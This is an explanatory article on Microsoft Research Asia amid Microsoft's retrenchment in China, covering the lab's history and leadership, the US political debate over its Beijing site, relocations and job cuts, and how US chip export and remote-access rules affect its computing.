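# Microsoft Research Asia during Microsoft's retrenchment in China

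## The laboratory and the dispute over keeping it in Beijing

Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) is Microsoft's research laboratory for the Asia-Pacific region. Microsoft opened it in Beijing in 1998, and Bill Gates chose the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee to set it up, according to The Abacus, a newsletter on AI in Asia. Its researchers work on computing systems, on software that handles language, speech and images, and on AI for science and industry. The lab lists staff in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong.

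Since 2023 Microsoft has moved or cut much of its engineering in China, and the United States has tightened its limits on the sale of advanced AI chips there. Both changes matter to Microsoft Research Asia, which needs computing power and whose researchers expect to choose their own topics. Some American politicians and analysts object to the laboratory being in Beijing at all.

### Size, work and place in Microsoft

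Accounts of MSRA's size differ but are probably compatible. The Abacus reports "hundreds of researchers", making it Microsoft's largest research laboratory outside the US headquarters. Karen Weise, Cade Metz and David McCabe put it at 800 people in their *New York Times* article *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024). Their figure is a headcount. The laboratory advertises for research engineers as well as researchers on Microsoft Research Asia's home page, and a place of that size also needs support staff, so the number of researchers is presumably some way below 800.

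MSRA belongs to Microsoft Research, the company's worldwide network of laboratories, and does research that may take years to reach a product, if it ever does. Most of Microsoft's technical staff in the region build products instead, within an umbrella organisation called the Microsoft Asia-Pacific R&D Group. The group had more than 3,000 engineers and scientists around 2011, according to APRICOT's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, a conference biography of its chairman at the time, and has since grown to roughly 7,000. The laboratory is older than the group. According to a 2018 Microsoft history, MSRA incubated several engineering centres, and MSRA and one of these centres became the basis for the whole group in 2006. If the 7,000 includes the laboratory, MSRA makes up about a ninth of it. News about Microsoft's engineers in China is therefore mostly about people who work on Bing, Office or Azure, the company's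 cloud computing business.

Eric Chang, then a senior director at MSRA, said in 2018 that Microsoft paid for the laboratory entirely out of its corporate budget. He estimated that researchers at other companies spent 30 to 80 per cent of their time lobbying for outside or product funding, and said that those who got product funding had to deliver within a year or so. The comparison, which flatters MSRA, comes from a company feature for the laboratory's twentieth anniversary. Having a single source of money also implies that the laboratory depended on keeping Microsoft satisfied, a point Chang did not dwell on.

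Many people in the field would name *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, from 2015, first among the laboratory's results. In it, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, all then at MSRA, showed how to train much deeper neural networks. A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Beyond a certain depth, extra layers had made networks perform worse, even on the data used to train them. An ordinary block of layers must learn to turn its input x into the desired output H(x). In the new design, each block learns only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and a shortcut adds x back, so the output is F(x) + x. If a block has nothing useful to add, training can push F towards zero, so that x passes through almost unchanged. The team trained a network of 152 layers this way and won that year's ImageNet contest in image classification. Today's large language models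 use the same kind of shortcut.

In 2018 Microsoft reported two more results from Beijing. One program answered questions about a document roughly as well as a person could. The other was a system that the company believed was the first to translate sentences of Chinese news into English as well as a bilingual human. On a Stanford reading test that counts how often a program's answer exactly matches a human reference answer, MSRA's program scored 82.65 per cent against a human score of 82.30. A program from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44 on the same test that month.

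MSRA is at least as well known for the people who left it. Kate Kaye, writing for the technology site Protocol, called it "China's Big Tech alma mater". *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published by The Dispatch, quotes the phrase and notes that former staff became a vice president at ByteDance's AI Lab, the chief technology officer of Alibaba and the chief scientist of Baidu. Wang's (2016) profile of the laboratory for a Chinese magazine began its list of alumni with Ya-Qin Zhang, the president of Baidu, who had run MSRA and later the R&D Group.

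Some of the influence came through mentoring. Leiphone's *我所知道的张磊* ("The Zhang Lei I know"), from October 2026, describes a contest between two MSRA teams around 2002 to write the better face-detection algorithm. Huang Zheng, the founder of the shopping company Pinduoduo, and Zhu Long, a co-founder of the face-recognition company Yitu, are among those who call Zhang Lei their mentor.

### Who runs it

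Microsoft's web pages are inconsistent about who leads the laboratory. Lidong Zhou, a specialist in distributed systems (many computers that work as one), became managing director in 2021 after Hsiao-Wuen Hon's 14 years in the post, according to Microsoft Research Asia's announcement. In March 2026, Microsoft's biography *Lidong Zhou* listed him as both managing director and chief scientist of the R&D Group. In September 2026, however, the only leader listed on the laboratory's "About us" page was Samir Mittal, "Vice President of R&D", while its home page still carried a message from Zhou as managing director. Microsoft's research profile of Zhou still listed him in that post on 28 October.

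Microsoft does not appear to have announced a change of managing director. Mittal's title differs from Zhou's, and the most recent of these pages points to Zhou, so most likely Zhou is still managing director and Mittal holds a senior post whose scope the company has not explained. The evidence would also fit a handover that is still under way.

The executives above the laboratory have changed. On 28 September 2026 Microsoft made Qi Zhang chairman of the R&D Group to replace the retiring Wang Yongdong, according to Sina's *紫竹高新区企业| 微软公司任命张祺博士为微软亚太研发集团主席* (2026). Zhang comes from the product side, where he built up Microsoft's search advertising team. In the same week, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* that Peter Lee was leaving the company. When he headed Microsoft Research, Lee was the laboratory's most prominent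 public defender.

### The debate reported in January 2024

Lee's defence was a reply to a *New York Times* article of 10 January 2024, in which Weise, Metz and McCabe reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Brad Smith, its president, had debated for at least a year what to do with the laboratory. The article cited four unnamed current and former Microsoft employees. US officials had asked the company whether it could go on running an advanced laboratory of that size in China. The options discussed included moving or closing the laboratory, although the employees said that Microsoft's leaders wanted to keep it where it was.

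Lee answered that nobody had discussed or advocated closing MSRA and that Microsoft was as committed to it as ever. The company also pointed to its limits on politically sensitive research and to its new site in Vancouver. TechNode had covered the site the previous June in *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023).

The two accounts contradict each other on closure, and outsiders have little evidence for judging between them. One comes from anonymous employees and the other from Lee, an executive who had strong reason to reassure the staff. But Lee's denial covered closing the laboratory, not moving it, and a company can argue for a year about an operation's future without anyone proposing to shut it. Most of what Lee said is therefore compatible with the account of a long debate that ended in favour of keeping the laboratory in Beijing.

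The politicians were blunter. In a post the next day, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, answered the question of what Microsoft should do with the laboratory: "Easy. Shut it down." He added that no American company should partner with China on AI in any way. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War* also describes an earlier warning from lawmakers, who cautioned Microsoft about its work in China after Smith met the country's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, in December 2023 and offered the company's help with the digital transformation of the Chinese economy. Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, was another critic. Like Hawley, he stressed that the Chinese government could use AI harmfully.

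### The case for closing or moving it

Hawley gave a verdict in his post but very little argument for it. His reasoning is roughly that the laboratory trains people and produces knowledge that China can use, that some of this use is military or repressive, and that China would have fewer such people and less such knowledge without the laboratory.

Hardly anyone disputes that people and knowledge have moved from the laboratory into China's technology sector. *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, starts from that point. Several top engineers at DeepSeek, the Chinese startup whose language model stunned the industry in January 2025, had developed their skills at the laboratory. Chang was proud of much the same movement of talent in 2018, and called the network of former staff one of Microsoft's greatest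 contributions to Chinese research and development.

Defenders reply that MSRA publishes its work, so an engineer in Seattle can use it as freely as one in Shenzhen. This is a good argument about papers. Anyone could read about residual networks in 2015, and the same paper from a laboratory in Vancouver would have helped Chinese companies just as much. The argument is weaker when researchers change jobs, because much of what they learn from strong colleagues, such as which problems are worth a year or why an experiment failed, is never published, and they take it with them to the next employer.

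Evidence of military or repressive use is thinner. Much of the argument goes back to April 2019, when the *Financial Times* reported that MSRA researchers had written three papers in 2018 with co-authors from the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission controls. The US Commerce Department had put the university on its list of restricted foreign organisations in 2015. One paper described how to reconstruct a person's surroundings from an image of the face, and experts told the newspaper that such methods could be used for surveillance. Senator Marco Rubio condemned the collaboration. Microsoft replied that its researchers did fundamental research with scholars worldwide, obeyed US and local law, and published the results so that everyone could benefit.

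The technical content was milder than the headlines. The description of the face paper fits *Faces as Lighting Probes* (2018), in which Renjiao Yi and colleagues estimate the light around a person from highlights on the skin, so that software can add virtual objects to a photograph with matching light. This is quite different from tracking dissidents. But a harmless topic only partly answers the critics, who also objected to the partner, because a military university gains experience from working with strong researchers whatever the paper is about.

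The careers of former staff and students are a better-documented route to repressive use. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to a group of Chinese companies over their part in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The group included two face-recognition companies, Yitu and Megvii. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang had joined Megvii after working on the residual networks paper, while Kaiming He, its first author, went to Facebook. So people who learned their trade at MSRA, or from its staff, did go on to companies that the US government links to repression. It is much harder to say whether those companies needed anything that only MSRA could have taught.

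Microsoft's presence probably adds less now than it did when the laboratory opened in 1998. Fewer than 20 multinational companies had research centres in China before 1997, compared with 750 by 2005, according to Chinese commerce ministry figures in The Abacus. MSRA was well funded and had few equivalents when it opened, and Chang claimed that it "sped up things" and proved that first-class research was possible in China. By 2018 Alibaba came close to MSRA on a leading test of reading. The critics' best examples are careers that began at the laboratory years ago, which closing it now would not undo.

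Closing the laboratory might even backfire, because hundreds of experienced researchers would need new jobs and Chinese AI companies would be the nearest employers. Moving it abroad would avoid this only for researchers willing to emigrate. Critics like Hawley can reply that the laboratory trains new people every year it stays open, so a single exodus might do less harm than another decade of steady departures. Which loss is larger depends on how many researchers would follow Microsoft abroad and how much better the laboratory trains them than a Chinese company would.

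Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI and research division in 2018, said the team in China had contributed to nearly every Microsoft product. The company credits Qi Zhang's search advertising team with a key part in growing a business that brought in more than $10 billion over nine years, and says Zhang's groups worked closely with MSRA to turn research into products. It does not separate the laboratory's share of such gains from that of the engineers, who far outnumber the researchers.

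Critics see those gains as the source of the problem. *Microsoft in China*, a report from the consultancy Horizon Advisory, places Microsoft among multinationals that put access to the Chinese market ahead of US national security. It recommends closer scrutiny from regulators and pressure from investors for a strategy that looks beyond China. AJ Grotto, who directed cybersecurity policy at the White House under Presidents Obama and Trump, told The Dispatch that Microsoft's relationship with China was "pretty unique". Product revenue does not answer the security objection, since a company can profit from an arrangement that harms its country. The argument from talent comes closer, because while researchers in Beijing work for MSRA, an American company rather than a Chinese competitor directs their work and has first use of the results.

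## What Microsoft moved, cut and kept in China

News reports tend to describe every change to Microsoft's workforce in China as a retreat, though the changes are quite different. With a relocation offer, an employee can take a Microsoft job in another country, and one who declines may be able to keep the old job. A job cut ends the employment. When a site closes, its staff may still find work elsewhere in the company. A full exit would mean that Microsoft stopped doing business in China, which it has not done.

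Microsoft considered leaving China in 2023, when some executives saw too much geopolitical risk for too little return, according to The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*, a Reuters investigation from August 2026. Microsoft put China's share of its global revenue at 1.5 per cent in 2024. Unnamed company sources said it stayed because it had a profitable business serving Chinese companies abroad, such as TikTok's owner ByteDance, and wanted access to Chinese engineers. Even so, corporate filings show that at least 15 of its branch offices and joint ventures in China have closed in five years.

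### The Vancouver laboratory

The one episode that plainly concerned MSRA was reported in June 2023, when the *Financial Times* wrote that the laboratory had begun seeking visas to move some of its best AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver. Four people familiar with the plans said that 20 to 40 staff might go, while a person close to Microsoft expected fewer that year. That would be 2.5 to 5 per cent of the laboratory's 800 people, but losing the strongest researchers would hurt Beijing more than the percentage suggests.

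Today in the Markets' *Microsoft to move AI experts from China to Canada*, a repost of the newspaper's article, reports that people who knew of the plan described it as a response to political tension and a way to stop Chinese companies from poaching researchers to build their own versions of ChatGPT. At least some of the researchers wanted to go. Two at MSRA had turned down offers from Chinese internet companies and were applying for Canadian visas. One mentioned the risk that the authorities would harass employees, which staff had discussed in internal meetings. The other hoped to recover "the vibrant tech discussion from the old days" in a third country.

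Microsoft replied that the number was inaccurate and that there was no "so-called Vancouver Plan", as 赵 reports in *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*. It gave no number of its own, but confirmed that it was opening a laboratory in Vancouver, that the lab would be "organisationally aligned with MSRA", and that some of the staff would come from China.

The resulting site is small. Microsoft (2023) describes it as an expansion of MSRA, and the site's web page, as revised in March 2026, listed 11 researchers. They work mainly on using large language models to design and run the infrastructure behind cloud computing and AI. The list does not show who came from Beijing, and it may omit people who emigrated but joined other Microsoft teams or have since left, so it cannot establish how many emigrated. Still, the small number is a reason for caution about later summaries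 such as The Next Web's *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure jobs in China*, which treats the 2023 relocation as completed without saying how many people went.

Two people told Reuters that Microsoft had considered closing MSRA but decided instead to relocate some of its top talent. If they are right, Peter Lee was wrong, or at least too sweeping, when he said in January 2024 that nobody had discussed closing it.

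### The offers of May 2024

Microsoft offered relocation to 700 to 800 engineers almost a year after the Vancouver move, and the offers went to different teams. Accounts of the retrenchment sometimes misdate these offers to 2023 and treat them as part of the Vancouver move. Coco Feng and Che Pan distinguished between the two at the time in the print version of their *South China Morning Post* report, *Microsoft ‘offers relocation for workers in China’*.

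The *Wall Street Journal* first reported on 16 May 2024 that Microsoft had asked 700 to 800 people to consider moving to the United States, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand, according to TechCentral. Most were engineers of Chinese nationality who worked on machine learning and cloud computing. Feng and Pan report in *Microsoft asks China-based AI workers to move overseas* that the employees had until 7 June to decide and could stay with the China team. Microsoft called this "an optional internal transfer opportunity" for "a subset of employees" and said it remained committed to the region. The reports name Azure and its machine learning teams, but none lists MSRA among the teams that received offers.

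One of Feng and Pan's two sources also said that Microsoft had stopped hiring in China. A single source is weak evidence for a general freeze, and MSRA has since advertised for researchers and research engineers, so any freeze either ended or did not cover the laboratory.

Early counts of the offers differ by a factor of eight. Lu (2024), in *Relocation of Microsoft’s Chinese AI Team Won’t Impact Related Operations in China*, reported around 100, based on social media posts. CNN's *Microsoft asks some employees in China to move to other countries* cited both a Chinese state media figure of at least 100 and the *Journal*'s figure of 800. The higher number is more believable because employees who posted online could see only their own team's emails, not the whole programme. Reuters later put the total for 2024 at 1,000, with destinations in the United States and three other Western countries.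 The number of countries matches the *Journal*'s list, and the higher total may include people who were told about the offer after the first week.

Only about a third of the 1,000 accepted a transfer, according to Reuters's two sources. Microsoft confirmed that it had offered transfers that year but gave no details. A third would be about 330 people, or roughly one in twenty of the R&D Group's 7,000 or so engineers and scientists.

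It is unclear how free employees were to decline the relocation offers. Microsoft told *China Daily* that those who stayed could continue in their current positions, but an insider quoted by Lu said that most of the affected employees could move to other positions at Microsoft. Unconfirmed posts described whole teams going to Seattle or Australia. An engineer who stayed but whose team left might keep a salary but not the work they had been doing. Dao Insights reported that some employees saw the offers as a "layoff in disguise". Microsoft does not seem to have dismissed anyone for declining in 2024, but it did so in Shanghai the following year.

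### Closures and cuts in 2025

The first event of 2025 was the closure of the IoT & AI Insider Lab in Shanghai, which was separate from MSRA's own site in the city. The lab opened in the Zhangjiang technology zone in 2019 to help local development of AI and the internet of things (everyday devices and machines connected to a network). Wency Chen, who reported the closure in *Microsoft shutters AI lab in Shanghai, signalling a broader pullback from China*, visited on 31 March and found the lab dark and empty, with the logo gone from the entrance. Nearby workers said it had closed in January or February. Microsoft did not immediately comment, but Chen's visit is good evidence that the site had closed. It is unclear what happened to the staff.

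A week later, an email appeared on Chinese social media announcing that operations in China would end on 8 April. Many readers thought it referred to Microsoft's operations. According to EqualOcean's *Breaking! Microsoft outsourcing rumoured to shut down China operations* (2025), Phoenix Tech traced the email to Shanghai Wicresoft, a contractor that Microsoft co-founded in 2002. Microsoft told Reuters that the rumour of its exit was inaccurate.

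About 2,000 people lost their jobs at Wicresoft, according to an estimate from the Chinese magazine Caijing that Baptista (2025) relayed in *Microsoft venture Wicresoft to halt China operations, lay off staff, report says*. Caijing linked the layoffs to Microsoft's decision to stop outsourcing after-sales support to the company. Microsoft held only 22 per cent of Wicresoft, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's Chinese joint-venture set to halt operations, lay off staff*. The people laid off were not Microsoft employees, and their customer support work had nothing to do with MSRA. Wicresoft may not have closed everything in China. TechRadar describes a withdrawal from certain Microsoft-related work, which was most of the contractor's business.

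In July 2025 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers had no direct access, so they passed instructions to "digital escorts", workers in the United States with security clearances, who entered the commands. An escort often knew less about the software than the engineer did and might not recognise a harmful command. Within days Microsoft said that its teams in China would no longer give technical help on the department's cloud. Microsoft did not announce this restriction as a job cut, and it applied to cloud support, which MSRA does not run.

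Microsoft also laid off staff in China that July, though later reports mention those layoffs mainly as a benchmark for severance pay. Cuts to Azure in Shanghai followed in October. Citing Phoenix Technology, TechNode reported that staff had received an email titled "Important Business Update", that some could move to Australia, and that Microsoft laid off those who declined. Severance was about three months' pay less than in July. Microsoft called workforce changes "a necessary and routine part" of running a business, which doesn't confirm anything about Shanghai. The account depends on employees who spoke to one Chinese outlet, and nobody has published how many jobs were cut. If the account is accurate, these engineers had a much harder choice than the people who could keep their jobs in May 2024.

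### The Azure cuts of June 2026

The most recent cuts are the best documented. On 5 June 2026 TechWeb's *消息称微软中国Azure研发“一锅端”了，最高补偿N+7* (2026) collected posts by people who described themselves as Microsoft employees. The posts said that Microsoft had dismissed more than 200 people and cut almost all of Azure's research and development in China. Four days later Feng (2026), in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs*, confirmed the main facts with five affected employees. Azure staff in Beijing and Shanghai had received emails saying their jobs would end on 6 July, and two sources estimated that 200 to 400 jobs were cut in total. Microsoft offered some of the affected staff a move to Canada.

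The severance terms support the posts. TechWeb reported a payment based on length of service plus four months' pay, with two more months for signing by 11 June and one for a transition period. The additional pay comes to as much as seven months, the same maximum that Feng's sources gave independently.

The two counts are compatible, since "more than 200" was an early minimum from people inside the affected teams and falls within the later estimate. It is unclear whether either figure includes employees who took a job in Canada. The share of Azure's workforce in China that was lost is harder to establish. The Miami Herald, citing the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, put it at roughly half, which would imply a workforce of 400 to 800 before the cuts. The employees who wrote that nearly everyone had gone may have meant only their own part of the business.

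TrendForce's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Up to 400 Azure Jobs in China* (2026) repeats a much larger figure from a Sina Finance column, according to which Microsoft has eliminated more than 4,000 jobs in China since 2023, out of nearly 15,000 worldwide. The worldwide total must be too low, because TechNode reported more than 15,000 cuts between May and October 2025 alone. The Chinese total is not safe to use either, because it far exceeds the known cuts at Microsoft itself and may include Wicresoft's 2,000 workers.

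Feng listed several units as unaffected: the developer division, the Microsoft Software Technology Centre Asia, and the Microsoft AI teams in Shanghai and Suzhou. MSRA was not on that list, but no report included it among the teams losing jobs either. Most likely, the cut to Azure engineering did not involve the research laboratory. Microsoft also kept the R&D Group running.

### Why Microsoft made the changes

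Many reports connect the June 2026 cuts with rules on moving data across borders. The American rule is the Justice Department's Data Security Program, in force since April 2025. It restricts how people in "countries of concern", including China, can access large sets of sensitive personal data about Americans and some government-related data. Selling them this data is generally illegal, but a company can employ them in jobs that involve the data if it meets federal security requirements, such as preventing them from accessing the identifiable data.

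The programme is a plausible reason to move engineers who work on Azure's global systems, since each may need access controls and a mistake could be a violation. But it does not require a company to dismiss them. *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Hundreds of Azure Jobs in China* (Jungco, 2026) presents the programme as background to the cuts, and the evidence supports little more than that. The employees Feng cites also linked the layoffs to tighter regulation, but Microsoft has not publicly given the programme as its reason.

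China's data laws are a weaker explanation for the cuts. The Data Security Law puts extra controls on data that the state considers important, and the Personal Information Protection Law sets conditions for sending personal information abroad, such as a government security assessment or a standard contract. Microsoft had already separated its Chinese cloud from the rest of Azure. According to The Next Web, a local company, 21Vianet, operates it on its own infrastructure. The laws may add to the cost of running teams across the border, but both date from 2021, five years before the cuts, so they do not account for the timing.

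Microsoft was also cutting jobs worldwide. TechWeb put the total since the start of 2025 at more than 24,000, including voluntary departures. Charlene Chen (2026), in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure jobs in China*, treated the June layoffs as both part of a global restructuring and a response to regulation. General cost-cutting could easily have reached Azure in China, but it does not explain why Microsoft offered to move some of the same people to Canada, where engineers are not cheap. Those offers suggest that the company wanted to keep some of the staff but have them work outside China.

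In IT Brew's *Microsoft is asking China-based AI employees to relocate*, Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gave another reason for the 2024 relocation offers. Cary said Chinese officials can pressure an employee's family to obtain information, so moving abroad protects both the employee and the company. This is an outsider's inference, and although it agrees with what the MSRA researcher said in 2023 about harassment, neither account shows that officials had pressured anyone at Microsoft.

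Other changes have more ordinary commercial causes. China has pushed domestic software since 2017, and five of the six government procurement guides that Reuters reviewed did not recommend Microsoft. Microsoft needs less local support for Windows and Office if it sells less of them to the Chinese state, which fits the end of the Wicresoft contract. Trivium China's *Is Microsoft quiet-quitting China?* (2025) suggested, as a guess, that compliance with US sanctions lay behind the Shanghai closure, and pointed out that Microsoft had also cut off services to Sun Yat-sen University and the genomics company BGI around that time.

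The cause is clear only for the defence cloud. ProPublica exposed a practice that alarmed officials in Washington, and Microsoft ended it within days. Regulation and global cost-cutting probably both contributed to the Azure cuts, but the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

### What happened to the laboratory's own people

No report describes mass layoffs at MSRA or the closure of its Beijing site. It has lost staff through individual moves, which are much harder to count. Some researchers went to Vancouver, and MSRA has also opened sites in Tokyo and Singapore since the United States began to restrict AI exports. The number of staff there who came from Beijing is not public. The laboratory's latest published headcount seems to be 800, from January 2024.

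Several senior people have left for Chinese employers. Tie-Yan Liu, a former assistant managing director of MSRA, went to head the Zhongguancun Academy, a new AI research and teaching institute in Beijing. Nan Duan, who had managed natural language research at MSRA, joined the Chinese AI startup StepFun in 2024. Their reasons for leaving cannot be inferred from their new jobs. MSRA was losing researchers to Chinese companies long before the retrenchment, and the chance to run an institute or join a fast-growing startup would attract people at any time.

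Reuters's sources did see a connection in the company as a whole. They said many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and technology firms where they could do top-level research and stay close to their families. Alain Crozier, who ran Microsoft's China operations until 2021, said the company had earlier cut attrition from about 17 per cent in the mid-2010s to under 10 per cent, partly by offering staff opportunities abroad. There is no comparable figure for the years since, or for MSRA alone.

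About two thirds of the engineers whom Microsoft offered jobs in Western countries in 2024 turned them down. That is the best available clue to what would happen if Microsoft moved the whole laboratory out of China, as some of its critics want. If MSRA's researchers chose in the same proportions, more than 500 of the 800 staff would stay behind, and Chinese employers could hire them. The number might well be lower, because the engineers could refuse and keep their jobs in 2024, and researchers with international reputations may find it easier to emigrate. But to move even half of the laboratory, Microsoft would need a much higher acceptance rate than the one third or so it got in 2024.

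## Access to computing power under US chip controls

MSRA kept its Beijing site, so many of its researchers still need computing power they can use from China. A team there might use an AI chip in a local server room or log in to one in a data centre abroad. US law treats these two cases quite differently. In both, Microsoft also has to allot the team time on the chip, and it can grant less access than the law allows.

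### How the rules measure a chip

The current controls began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology. From 21 October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes the review policy as a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS would refuse most applications.

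BIS now calls the measure "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. A chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying the speed by the bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting the speed at a different bit length. If the scores at different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on most data sheets. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros do not count.

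Nvidia rates its A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4 per cent above the threshold. Its 8-bit speed, 624 trillion, gives the same TPP. The A100 also exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so BIS very likely chose both thresholds with this chip in mind. AMD's MI300X, released in December 2023, performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 20,900, more than four times the TPP threshold.

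Nvidia soon got around the 2022 rule with the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but needed no licence because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. BIS closed this gap with a second rule, also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. According to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, the bureau dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The density test covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine to replace a large one.

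| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Licence needed to send it to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 125 | 2,000 | No |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Since October 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 4,992 | Since November 2023 |
| AMD MI250X | 383 | about 6,100 | Since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | Yes, with case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | Yes, with case-by-case review since January 2026 |

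The controls apply to sending and transferring chips, so MSRA could keep using any A100s that had reached Beijing before October 2022. It also had about a year in which it could buy A800s without a licence. Microsoft has not published how many of either chip it has in Beijing.

### The rules since 2025

Few of the chip controls BIS introduced in 2025 lasted. In January it issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and added a control on the weights (the learned numbers) of some advanced AI models. The next administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In April 2025 the US government also required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip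 made for the Chinese market, but allowed sales to resume that summer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the change that matters more for Beijing on 15 January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it names the H200 as an example. The MI300X also qualifies, though its TPP is only just under the limit. Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips do not qualify, so applications for them still face a presumption of denial.

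Case-by-case review comes with many conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay supplies to American customers, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the recipient must screen anyone who uses them remotely. This easier policy also covers only exports from the United States, so Microsoft could not use it to move an H200 from a data centre in Tokyo to Beijing.

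### When the buyer in China is American

Microsoft needs a licence to send a controlled chip to its own laboratory in Beijing. The requirement depends on the chip's destination, and the 2026 policy refers to "end-users located in China" without exempting American-owned ones. In 2022, BIS made a concession to users in China headquartered in the United States, but according to ArentFox Schiff's summary, it concerned items for making semiconductors, which would not help a laboratory train AI models.

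Since November 2023 BIS has also required licences for chips sent elsewhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that this is meant to stop Chinese companies from setting up servers in another country and training their models there. Some exporters wondered whether the requirement had lapsed along with the 2025 rule. BIS told them in June 2026 that it had not, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) trace the confusion to the 2025 rule, which had only moved the older requirement to another part of the regulations.

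Under US chip controls, an American company in Beijing and a Chinese company in Singapore both need a licence, while an American company in Vancouver does not. The China rules apply to MSRA's sites in Beijing and Shanghai but not to those in Vancouver and Tokyo. They also apply in Hong Kong, which the United States treats as part of China for export purposes. In November 2026, BIS began to require licences for chips going to Singapore because of the risk of smuggling, but it exempted qualifying users with American headquarters as long as the exporter reports the shipment.

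Where researchers work matters much more than their nationality. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, but ArentFox Schiff notes that the 2022 chip controls did not apply to such "deemed exports". A Chinese researcher who moved from Beijing to Vancouver could therefore use chips that Microsoft could not readily ship to former colleagues in Beijing.

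### Using chips abroad from Beijing

Until November 2026, the chip rules did not stop those colleagues from logging in to the same machines. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export under its regulations. The reasoning is that the user sends data and instructions and gets results back, but never receives the chip. A researcher in Beijing could therefore train a model on A100s in Japan even when Microsoft would have needed a licence to ship one to China. Other restrictions still applied, such as those on weapons and military uses.

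BIS narrowed this freedom on 19 November 2026. It said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip controls. Exporters now need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, about 2,400 A100s or 570 MI300Xs, and linked data centres count as one. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

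The new rule probably does not affect MSRA's access, because the laboratory belongs to a company with its headquarters in Washington state. However, Microsoft's operations in China include locally registered subsidiaries, and a strict reader could argue that one of these has its headquarters in Beijing. In 2023 BIS explained that "headquartered" includes parent entities, which suggests judging a subsidiary by the group it belongs to. But the bureau wrote that explanation to cover more Chinese companies, not to exempt American ones.

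On the strict reading, the limit could affect MSRA even though its own experiments are small. Sixty-four MI300Xs amount to about 1.3 million TPP, a ninth of the limit. However, Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese companies from the rest, which suggests that all such customers at a data centre count towards one total. MSRA could therefore be using a data centre where Microsoft customers such as ByteDance had already exceeded the limit. The licence requirement applies to exporting chips or transferring them abroad, so it does not seem to cover chips that have never left the United States. Microsoft could let its researchers in Beijing use those instead.

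Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, who sponsored the Senate version, argue in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that the 2018 export control law does not explicitly cover such access. The House passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the bill then went to the Senate banking committee. In June 2026, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* listed no action after the bill reached the Senate on 13 January.

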